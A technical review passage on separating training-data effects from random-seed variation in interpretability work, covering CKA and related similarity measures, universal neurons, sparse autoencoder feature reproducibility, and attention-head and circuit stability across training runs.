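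Chen and Bonner also found shared components in untrained networks, where they reflected simple features such as gradients of brightness, so a shared component is not necessarily a product of training. In a preliminary analysis, networks trained on very different pictures, including faces, objects and places, also shared some components. Two models trained on different corpora could therefore have high CKA because of a few components that almost any corpus would produce, even if the corpora affected the rest of the layer differently.

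Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, tested whether 24 similarity measures can distinguish a change of data from a change of seed. They fine-tuned BERT models from the MultiBERTs to recognise sentiment. They altered the training sentences to different degrees and used five models with different seeds for each degree. A good measure should rate two models trained on the same version of the data as more alike than two trained on different versions. Each measure's score is the area under a precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every same-data pair ranks above every other pair. Random ranking would score about 0.29 with three groups of five models, and less with more groups.

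In one set of results, the best of 24 similarity measures scored only 0.62, so changing the seed often appeared to alter representations more than changing the data did. CKA and the correlation of distance matrices both scored 0.61, Procrustes 0.52 and PWCCA 0.35. In the corresponding test with image classifiers, CKA scored 0.90 and the correlation of distance matrices 0.98.

When Klabunde and colleagues replaced some of the correct sentiment labels with random ones, CKA scored 0.59, but a measure that rotates one layer onto the other and averages the cosines between matching activation vectors scored 0.99. The changed labels clearly affected the models, and a researcher who relied on CKA alone could have missed most of the effect. The cosine measure did worse than CKA on the altered sentences, scoring 0.45, and no measure did well on every test.

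These experiments changed the fine-tuning data, and different pretraining corpora might be easier or harder to tell apart. CKA ranked first when averaged over all the tests on language models, so it is a reasonable default. Adding Procrustes would partly make up for CKA's insensitivity to smaller components. As with layers, researchers should choose the measures before they see the results.

### Mapping one BERT onto another

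All of these measures allow for linear differences at most, so they could miss information that two runs share in forms only a nonlinear transformation would match. Ren and colleagues measured how well the layers of all 25 MultiBERTs map onto one another.

They call two models perfectly similar if a smooth, invertible map takes every activation in one to the matching activation in the other. To look for such a map, they trained an invertible neural network. Each of its steps splits an activation vector into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and computes

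y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁),

where s and t are learned functions, and the multiplication is separate for each coordinate. The first part passes through unchanged, so anyone who has the output can recompute s and t and recover x₂ as (y₂ − t(y₁)) · exp(−s(y₁)). No information is lost, however complicated s and t are.

After this alignment, the average distance between two models' sentence vectors was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6. It rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 in layers 7 to 12. Like the image classifiers, the BERT models differ most in their deeper layers.

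The size of these distances is hard to interpret. They are in the units of the activations, so a layer with larger activations would show larger distances even if the match were equally good. This could explain part of the threefold rise with depth. There is also no comparison with models trained on other text, so it isn't clear whether 0.06 is large.

Another problem in Ren and colleagues' comparison with linear methods is that the errors of the different methods may not be comparable. On one task, linear regression had an average error of 0.100 on the sentences used to fit the map, and PWCCA had 0.055, but least-squares regression should fit those sentences at least about as well as any other linear map.

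An invertible map is also a lenient test of similarity. In a space with many dimensions, a flexible enough map can take any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size, so a good fit is evidence of similarity only if it holds on new sentences and the network that learns the map has limited capacity. If a researcher used such a map to compare models trained on two corpora, it might remove the differences that the corpora caused.

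### Using a seed baseline to compare training conditions

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) show in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* how a seed baseline changes the interpretation of a similarity score. They trained image networks on the same computer-generated pictures but with different targets, such as an object's distance, rotation or category. They used CKA on 2,000 new images to compare networks trained on different targets, and also networks trained on the same target with different seeds.

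In the early and middle layers, networks with different targets often differed no more than networks with different seeds. They diverged in the last few layers, most of all when the target was rotation. A researcher who examined only a middle layer could have concluded that the target made no difference. CKA is not very sensitive to smaller components, so the middle layers may still differ in ways it didn't detect. Xie and colleagues also warn that current measures may miss subtle differences.

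Without a seed baseline, even a large difference between two models could come from either the training data or the random seed. In *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data*, Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues (2023) trained one detector on photographs of streets and another on scenes from a video game. Both started from a network already trained on photographs. Only the head, the final part that locates and labels objects, started with new random weights. The average CKA between the two detectors was 0.59 over all layers and between 0.30 and 0.34 in the head.

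Ljungqvist and colleagues repeated everything with a second seed and plotted comparisons across the two seeds, but they report no average for detectors trained on the same images from different seeds. The closest substitute is a pair trained on the same video-game scenes from the same initial weights, with training limited to the head in one of them. The CKA between their heads was 0.61 to 0.65, much higher than the 0.30 to 0.34 for different kinds of image, which suggests that the kind of image has an effect. It also shows that heads can differ considerably even with the same training images and initial weights. Two detectors with different seeds might score lower still, in which case the images would account for less of the gap.

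These values also depend on the number of test inputs. If two unrelated layers each contain p independent random activations, their linear CKA on n inputs is about p/(p + n). This is 0.98 for 10,000 activations and 200 inputs, and 0.07 for BERT's 768 neurons and 10,000 sentences. The upward bias is smaller in real layers because their activations are correlated. But Ljungqvist and colleagues used 200 images, and their early layers have thousands of activations per image, so this bias may partly explain the values above 0.9 that they found there.

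The choice of inputs can affect the measured similarity between two models even when there are many inputs. Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets and found that the CKA between two models could change considerably from one dataset to another. It changed most for pairs with moderate average similarity. A researcher should therefore use the same inputs for the seed baseline and the corpus comparison.

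## How many neurons and dictionary features recur across seeds

Most similarity measures ignore rotation, so two layers can score highly even if no neuron in one behaves like any neuron in the other. To support a claim about individual neurons or features, for example that models trained on corpus A have a neuron for legal citations and models trained on corpus B don't, a researcher has to know how often a particular neuron or SAE feature recurs when only the seed changes.

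### Universal neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched for matching neurons in the GPT-2 runs from the Mistral project, five at each of two sizes. They recorded the activation of every hidden unit in the feed-forward layers on 100 million tokens from the Pile. For each neuron in one run, they found the most strongly correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four runs of the same size.

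The best of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high even if no real counterpart exists, so Gurnee and colleagues also computed a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other run by a random matrix, which is roughly a random rotation. This keeps the layer's information but replaces its neurons with arbitrary mixtures of them. The excess correlation of neuron i is

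excess(i) = average over runs m of [max ρ(i, neuron j of m) − max ρ(i, mixture j of m)],

where ρ is the ordinary Pearson correlation and each maximum is over all j. If neurons were no more alike across runs than arbitrary directions, the excess would be about zero.

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they acknowledge that this threshold has no principled basis. In one GPT-2 medium run, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) met this threshold. The share was similar in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model but 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small. Neurons with a close match in one run usually had close matches in all the others.

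Universal neurons tend to be inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing. Some respond when the previous token contains a comma, and others respond to medical text. The activations of most non-universal neurons roughly follow a bell curve.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five GPT-2 small runs through training, using 5 million tokens of text and applying the threshold to each pair of runs separately. The share of universal neurons was 4.7 percent a quarter of the way through training, 5.6 percent at the halfway point and 5.7 percent at three quarters. More than 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, rising to above 90 percent in the last two layers. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At the last checkpoint,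 it was 11.3 percent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4 percent with 0.6.

Setting the universal neurons to zero substantially changed the models' predictions, most of all in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all the other neurons to zero changed the predictions very little. This result is surprising because those other neurons make up about 94 percent of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, and it needs replication.

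If a neuron in a model trained on corpus A has no counterpart in a model trained on corpus B, the difference in corpus is unlikely to be the reason, because at least 94 percent of neurons would also have no close counterpart in a second model trained on A. A researcher could still compare the share of universal neurons between corpora with the share within each corpus. The within-corpus share has to be measured on models of the same architecture, since it differed threefold between GPT-2 small and medium.

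Two runs may have learned the same concepts even if few of their neurons match. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and two runs could spread the same concept over different combinations of neurons. SAE features are directions in activation space, not individual neurons, so they might recur more often than neurons do.

### The seed of the dictionary

An SAE has a seed of its own, and a researcher can isolate its effect by training two SAEs on the same model.

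*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed.

Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose measured the cosine similarity between every encoder direction in one SAE and every encoder direction in the other. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and did the same for the decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosines are at least 0.7.

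Only 42 percent of the features were shared, and only 30 percent were for an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs recovered some of the missing features, but slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of each one's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description predicted fairly well where the feature would be active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained one SAE on each of two models and found the citation feature in only one could easily have attributed the difference to the training corpus.

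The share of matches also depends on the matching criterion. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three:

- the average cosine between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the other SAE
- the share of features whose nearest neighbour has a cosine above 0.7
- the share that also pass the stricter test of agreement between encoder and decoder.

The average similarity is the hardest measure to interpret, because many moderate similarities can give the same average as a mix of perfect matches and failures. Requiring one-to-one matches seems to matter less. Paulo and Belrose found that nearly the same share of features matched when they used nearest neighbours instead of the Hungarian algorithm.

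### Dictionary size, architecture and training data

Small dictionaries are much more reproducible than large ones. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with only 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3 percent) matched across five seeds.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found that the share of features that matched across seeds fell as SAEs grew, from 91.8 percent with 512 features to 87.0 percent with 4,096 and 54.5 percent with 32,768. These SAEs used the output of gemini-embedding-2, an embedding model that turns a whole text into one vector. Most other studies use the activations at each token inside a language model, where the figures could differ. Peng and colleagues also compared only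 decoder directions, which is a more lenient criterion than Paulo and Belrose's.

Although the share of matching features fell, their number rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. Apparently, as a dictionary grows, the number of reproducible features increases, but the number of other features increases faster.

Overlap between seeds also depends on how the SAE limits the number of active features. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, while the older ReLU SAE adds a penalty proportional to the total activation. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU SAEs.

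Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the same question with many more seeds. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to that feature's was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 percent of them. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent.

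| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE is the most reproducible but gives the least accurate reconstruction. JumpReLU is nearly as accurate as TopK and has about a third as many unstable features.

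Two SAEs might also disagree because neither has seen enough data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B with an SAE trained on 500 million. By Paulo and Belrose's criterion, the share of features that matched the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2.2 to 16.9 to 28.9 percent for BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK, and from 28.4 to 41.1 to 47.3 percent for ReLU. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have stabilized.

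These figures may overstate how well features recur across seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matching features have the same position in both SAEs. With at least 16,000 positions, this would almost never happen by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that were all trained with the same seed. They suspect the shared seed explains another group's success in matching features between layers.

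More data doesn't remove the disagreement altogether. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 percent.

Short training may explain the lowest published figure for feature overlap across seeds. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features matched between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. It counted two features as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The paper attributes the low overlap to the large dictionaries, but Paulo and Belrose found far more overlap with large dictionaries. The matching criterion is also an unlikely cause, since Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matches with nearest neighbours as with one-to-one pairing.

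| Study | Activations | Features in the SAE | Matched across SAE seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Sentence averages from a 7B reasoning model | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Embeddings of whole texts | 512 / 4,096 / 32,768 | 91.8% / 87.0% / 54.5% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, feed-forward layer | 32,768 | 42% |
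| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feed-forward layer | about 131,000 | 30% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Dense and pruned models, including Gemma 3 and Llama | 8 times the model's width | 1.1–3.9% |

### The nested baseline

When Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 131,000 features each on a single copy of Llama 3 8B, from different seeds, 70 percent of the features had no match. If a researcher fits SAEs of the same size to two models trained on different corpora and also finds that 70 percent of the features have no match, that result is no evidence that the corpus had any effect.

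To separate the causes, the researcher needs comparisons at three levels. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Comparison | What differs | Features matched |
|---|---|---|
| Two SAEs on one model | SAE seed | 30% |
| SAEs on two models trained on the same corpus | SAE seed and model seed | 22% |
| SAEs on two models trained on different corpora | SAE seed, model seed and corpus | 20% |

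In this example, 80 percent of the features fail to match between corpora. Of those 80 percentage points, the SAE seed accounts for 70, the model seed for 8 and the corpus for 2.

The match rates in the previous section are all first-level, because each study compared SAEs trained on a single fixed model. The baseline for a claim about the corpus is the second-level match rate, which could be much lower. Gurnee and colleagues' result for neurons does reflect variation in the model seed, but SAE features may recur more often than neurons.

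Five models per corpus and two SAEs per model give 190 pairs of SAEs. Ten of these pairs share a model, 80 come from different models trained on the same corpus, and 100 come from different corpora. Treating the pairs as independent would be pseudoreplication, so the researcher should average the four SAE comparisons for each pair of models. The earlier permutation test for distances between models then applies, with the share of unmatched features as the distance. The smallest possible p-value is again 0.008, however many SAEs the researcher trains. As with probes, one SAE per model is enough for a valid test, but a second reduces the noise and shows how much of the mismatch comes from the SAEs.

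All the SAEs should learn from activations on the same text, such as an equal mixture of A and B. Otherwise, they could differ because of their own training data even if the models were identical. Peng and colleagues kept the embedding model fixed and trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, and between 26 and 59 percent of the features matched. They didn't report the share that matches across seeds at that size, but it would be about 65 percent if it falls steadily with each doubling of the dictionary. By that rough estimate, training the SAEs on different text lowered the share by 6 to 39 percentage points.

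### Comparing features between separately trained models

The researcher has to use the same matching criterion at all three levels. Cosine similarity between decoder directions works only at the first level, because independent training runs don't share a coordinate system.

Suppose the second model is an exact copy of the first, except for a random rotation Q of its 768-dimensional residual stream. A feature with decoder direction d in the first model has direction Qd in the second, and the cosine between them is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. Even the closest of 32,768 unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15. With a threshold of 0.7, no features would match, although the models are functionally identical. If the models have different widths, the cosine is undefined.

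Cosines can still be meaningful between models that share a starting point. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* compares each model with pruned copies of itself, which keep roughly the same coordinates. Two models that continue training from one checkpoint on different corpora may also share roughly the same coordinates.

For separately trained models, a researcher can instead run both on the same text and correlate their features' activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did for neurons. This works because each activation is a single number that doesn't depend on the model's coordinates. Peng and colleagues used this method on SAEs with 131,072 features from two embedding models of different widths. About 11,000 features (8 percent) had a correlation of at least 0.7 with a feature from the other model, and about 27,000 (21 percent) had one of at least 0.5. The models differ in architecture, training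 data and seed, so the effect of the data can't be determined from these figures alone. The choice of test text also matters, because a feature for legal citations can't be matched using text that contains none.

Another approach is to train one dictionary for several models, so that a given feature has the same index in each. *SharedSAE* (2026) does this for four model families. It then adds a new model by training only that model's encoder, decoder and biases. When each of the four families was treated in turn as the new one, the dictionary explained 75 to 79 percent of the variance in its activations.

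A crosscoder also learns a common list of features, with a separate encoder and decoder for each source of activations. Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoLens*, used crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies them to checkpoints from pretraining. For two models A and B, a crosscoder computes

f = TopK(ReLU(x(A)·E(A) + x(B)·E(B) + b)),
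x̂(A) = f·D(A) + b(A) and x̂(B) = f·D(B) + b(B),

where x(A) and x(B) are the two models' activations on the same token, E and D are encoder and decoder matrices, and the b terms are constants. ReLU sets negative values to zero. There is only one list of feature activations, f, and both reconstructions use it. If a feature's decoder direction is long for A and almost zero for B, the feature helps to reconstruct only A's activations, which suggests that it is specific to A.

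Shared dictionaries and crosscoders represent two models in the same coordinates, but they don't remove variation between seeds. A crosscoder also starts from random weights, and even two models trained on the same corpus could produce features that appear specific to one of them. Researchers therefore have to train crosscoders on same-corpus pairs too, and check whether pairs from different corpora produce more of these model-specific features. Sharing an index across models also assumes some of what the researcher wants to test, because training encourages the dictionary to use one feature for both models wherever that reduces the error.

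### A useful decomposition or a stable core

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. An SAE's training objective has many local optima, and each seed can end in a different one. Paulo and Belrose compare finding features to dividing a space into categories, which people can do in several equally useful ways. On this reading, the number of features that two models have in common depends as much on the SAEs as on the models.

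Gerasimov and colleagues instead find that most features are stable across seeds. In their main experiment, most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction, and the model's predictions based on it, much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Frequency can't explain this, because stable features are only about 2.4 times as active, which is less than the fourfold difference in the number removed.

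Even the unstable features may reflect something reproducible. If several of a model's true features lie in one plane, an SAE can represent that plane with many different sets of directions, and SAEs trained with different seeds may learn different sets. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial 32-dimensional data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features with almost every seed, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about 25 percent of the time.

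In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. This is weaker evidence, because the effective dimension of the unstable features is about 60 percent of the whole space's dimension. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60 percent of the variance on average.

Peng and colleagues propose that representations consist of fixed "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an SAE of limited size recovers the atoms most common in its training text, and that a larger SAE recovers more of them. This would explain why, as the dictionary grows, the number of matching features rises but their share of the dictionary falls. In their SAEs and in those of Gerasimov and colleagues, common features tend to be more reproducible. But the proof assumes that the atoms exist, and the experiments used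 embedding models.

Most of the measurements are not in dispute. The main disagreement is over whether better or larger SAEs would eventually converge. Since there is a stable core of features, a practical compromise for now could be to train several SAEs on each model and compare only the features that recur in all of them. This takes more than a few SAEs, because a feature with a 50 percent chance of reappearing in each additional SAE would still appear in all of four additional SAEs about 6 percent of the time.

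Restricting the comparison to stable features lowers the noise floor but might also remove much of the effect of the training data. Unstable features tend to be rare and to respond to particular fragments of words. Automatic descriptions mention substrings for 39 percent of unstable features, compared with 11 percent of stable ones. Corpora differ most in their rare words, so some of the features that a corpus affects most may be those that SAEs reproduce least reliably.

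A plausible description doesn't help identify reliable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, yet their automatic descriptions could still score well. This drop in stability also shows that reproducibility depends on the model and not only on the SAE. Models trained on corpus B could therefore have less stable features than models trained on corpus A, so researchers have to measure the baseline separately for each corpus.

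## How far attention heads and circuits recur across seeds

Attention heads are parts of the model itself, so comparing them doesn't involve the extra random seed that a dictionary of features introduces. The researcher still has to decide which heads in two runs correspond, and the two runs' circuits can match in one respect and differ in another.

### Behaviour, kind, position and timing

Suppose two runs both complete "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna", so the behaviour recurs. If both runs rely on a head that attends to the name that appears only once, the kind of component recurs too. The head's position could still differ, with the head in layer 7 of one run and layer 9 of the other, even if it forms after the same amount of training in both.

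Trott draws similar distinctions and also considers whether components connect to each other in the same way and whether they occupy the same region of weight space. On this view, two circuits must at least share a function to count as the same. A claim about training data could concern any of these properties, and some vary much more between seeds than others.

### Matching heads by what they attend to

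Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement, in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models. Twenty-four of these have 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward layers, and use one of two optimisers. They trained each of the 24 in 50 runs on 2 billion tokens of C4, a web corpus. The other two configurations are GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers, with each optimiser, trained in five runs each on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText.

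For a given text, a head produces a table of attention weights, with one row per token and one column for each token it could attend to. The rows and columns mean the same thing in every run, so the tables need no alignment. Bali and colleagues compare them as follows:

1. Choose one run as the anchor. Take a head in the anchor and a head in the same layer of another run, and compute the cosine similarity of their tables on one prompt.
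2. Average the cosine over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat this for every head in that layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all the other runs.

The stability of head i is therefore

S(i) = average over runs n of [max over heads j of (average over prompts p of cos(A(i, p), A(j, n, p)))],

where A is a head's attention table.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average head stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer models was usually 40 to 80 percent of the way up, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches between heads in different layers, the scores rose slightly. Most heads' best matches were still at a similar depth, but for heads in the middle layers the best match was more often in a neighbouring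 layer.

Each of these profiles comes from a single anchor. In the smaller models, each profile averages comparisons with 49 other runs, but an unusual anchor would affect all 49.

### What unrelated heads would score

A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated heads would score, and Bali and colleagues don't report that baseline. The baseline must be above zero. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine between two heads' attention tables can't be negative either. Heads in these models also can't attend to later tokens, so nearly half of every table is zero. The first row is the same for every head, because the first token can attend only to itself.

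The cosine is easy to calculate for some idealised heads.

| Pair of heads | Prompt of 5 tokens | Prompt of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One attends to the previous token, the other to the first token | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| One attends to the previous token, the other equally to all tokens so far | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Both put 70% of their weight on the first token and the rest on different tokens | 0.92 | 0.85 |

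The last row matters most in practice, because heads in trained language models often put much of their weight on the first token. Two such heads could distribute the remaining weight quite differently and still score 0.85.

These baselines fall as prompts get longer. Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply between prompts of 5 and 50 tokens, and they suggest this is because longer prompts allow more varied interactions between tokens. The falling baseline could also explain part of the drop.

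Taking the best match raises the score further. If the cosines between unrelated heads were normally distributed with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the best of 8 would average 0.61 and the best of 16 would average 0.66. The best of all 64 heads in an 8-layer model would average 0.75, so the higher scores for matches across layers are not evidence of better correspondence.

The baseline probably also differs between layers. Bali and colleagues compared each head with the others in its own layer and found that heads in early and late layers resembled one another, while those in middle layers were more distinct. If all eight heads in a layer had nearly the same attention table, each would have an excellent match in every run. Some of the dip in the middle layers may therefore reflect a lower baseline there.

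One could correct each head's match score by subtracting its similarity to the closest other head in its own layer and run, much as Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline from their neuron correlations. A head that scores 0.90 with its match in another run and 0.40 with its closest neighbour has a real counterpart. If the neighbour scores 0.88, the match is weak evidence of one. This correction is too strict when two heads in a run do the same job, since each would cancel the other's score. Bali and colleagues have released their weights, so anyone could try it.

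Two heads in the anchor run can also have the same best match in the other run, so the measure can't show when one run has two heads of some kind and the other has only one. It doesn't account for what a head copies from the tokens it attends to.

### The optimiser changes the noise floor

Half of the configurations use the optimiser Adam and half use AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with feed-forward layers and in all the models without them, but made little difference in the shallower models with feed-forward layers. Prediction error barely changed. The sizes of the stability gains appear only in plots.

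For GPT-2-small, the AdamW runs also used twice the learning rate of the Adam runs, so weight decay may not have caused all of that gain. The smaller models used the same learning rate with both optimisers.

Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help determine what a head attends to, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability across layers was negative in all 18 configurations with four or more layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. With only two layers, a correlation is always 1 or −1. They suggest that runs diverge partly because their weights grow unchecked.

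Another explanation is that smaller query weights make attention more even, which raises the similarity of all heads, related or not. Suppose two heads each put a share w of their attention on a different token and spread the rest evenly over 50 tokens. The cosine between these two rows of attention weights is

(1 − w²) / (1 − w² + 50w²).

This is 0.17 when w is 0.3 and 0.66 when w is 0.1. Weight decay could therefore raise stability without making different runs rely more on the same heads. Correcting for the baseline would help separate the two explanations. Whichever is right, a noise floor from Adam runs can't be used to compare AdamW runs.

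Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads across architectures and optimisers, which fits with the runs making similar predictions. But they measured the stream with CKA, which is on a different scale from their measure for heads. With 512 dimensions and one activation vector for each of the 100 prompts, unrelated layers would score about 0.84 on linear CKA. They used a nonlinear version and may have used more than one vector per prompt, so the actual baseline is uncertain.

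Bali and colleagues also set each head's output to zero in turn, measured how much the model's perplexity rose, and correlated this rise with the heads' stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative with depth, and they conclude that unstable heads matter more in later layers. A layer with 8 heads needs a correlation beyond ±0.71 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so their conclusion is better treated as a hypothesis. If it is right, an analysis that ignores unstable heads would miss some of the most important ones.

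### Heads form at the same time but in different layers

Trott followed one simple kind of head, which attends to the previous token, through the training of nine Pythia runs at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. A head's score is the average weight it gives to the preceding token,

R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n,

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence. The sentences came from ten English stories, and Trott recorded the highest-scoring head in each run at 16 checkpoints.

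| Property | Result across seeds and sizes |
|---|---|
| Onset | Around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and slightly earlier in larger models |
| Peak | Higher in larger models, by about 0.07 per unit of log parameters |
| Trajectory | Average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes |
| Layer | Layer 3 or layer 4 in the 14M runs, with little consistency between sizes |

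A single curve fitted to all runs at all four sizes explained 95 percent of the variance in the highest score. Trott concludes that these heads are systematic in when they appear but not in where they appear.

The trajectory correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at around the same step will be highly correlated, even if they end at different heights. There is also no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed at steps 550 and 950 would appear to have formed together. The higher peak in larger models may be partly due to chance, because the maximum is taken over 16 times as many heads in the 410M model as in the 14M model.

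Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same pattern for heads that help with ambiguous words. They searched all 154 checkpoints of the nine 14M runs for heads that attend from an ambiguous word back to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb", where "lamb" means meat. The largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every run. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

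This is not independent confirmation, because the two studies used the same models and may have found some of the same heads. The informative word always came immediately before the ambiguous one, so any head that attends to the previous token would score well. When Rivière and Trott inserted extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the strongest head in the main 14M model attended mostly to "of".

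They also tested whether the heads affect the model's performance, measured by how well the distance between a word's representations in two sentences predicts human judgements of how related its meanings are. In the main 14M model, they disabled two candidate heads, separately and together, by setting their query and key weights to zero. This removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's original performance than disabling other heads in the same layer. In the main 410M model, the effect was about 30 times smaller. They didn't repeat these interventions on the other seeds, so the only evidence that the heads' function recurs across seeds is where the heads attend.

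*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares four runs of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer. The runs differ in initial weights and data order. An earlier study had identified the heads that attend to the previous token, those that attend to the current token, and the induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. In the table, 0:1 means head 1 of layer 0.

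| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

All three kinds of head recur in every run, but their indices within the layer vary, as expected. The number of induction heads also varies, as two runs have one and two runs have two. If a model trained on corpus A had two induction heads and a model trained on corpus B had one, the seed alone could explain the difference.

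Each kind of head is always in the same layer, but only one arrangement is possible in this two-layer model. An induction head uses the output of a previous-token head, so the previous-token head must be in the first layer and the induction head in the second.

Wang and colleagues also estimated how changes to each head's weights relate to the model's loss on individual tokens, and used the results to draw a map of tokens for each run. The maps look much alike across the four seeds. For example, all have a protruding group of spaces and line breaks. This group formed in a similar way in seeds 1 and 2 but differently in seeds 3 and 4. The comparison is mostly visual, and Wang and colleagues examined only seed 1 closely.

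### Few studies test whole circuits across seeds

To show that a circuit recurs across seeds, a researcher must look for it in several pretraining runs and intervene on its components in each. A literature search found no study that does this in full for a language model trained on ordinary text. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, says that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it would exist under a different seed.

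The closest match is *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. When Pythia models choose between the two names, their accuracy falls well below chance early in training and then recovers. In the released models, the low point comes within the first 3,000 steps. Independently trained variants show the same dip at about the same time. The paper also reports related reversals in causal effects between early and late training in independently trained GPT-2 models and in OLMo, but it doesn't assume that all these models share a circuit.

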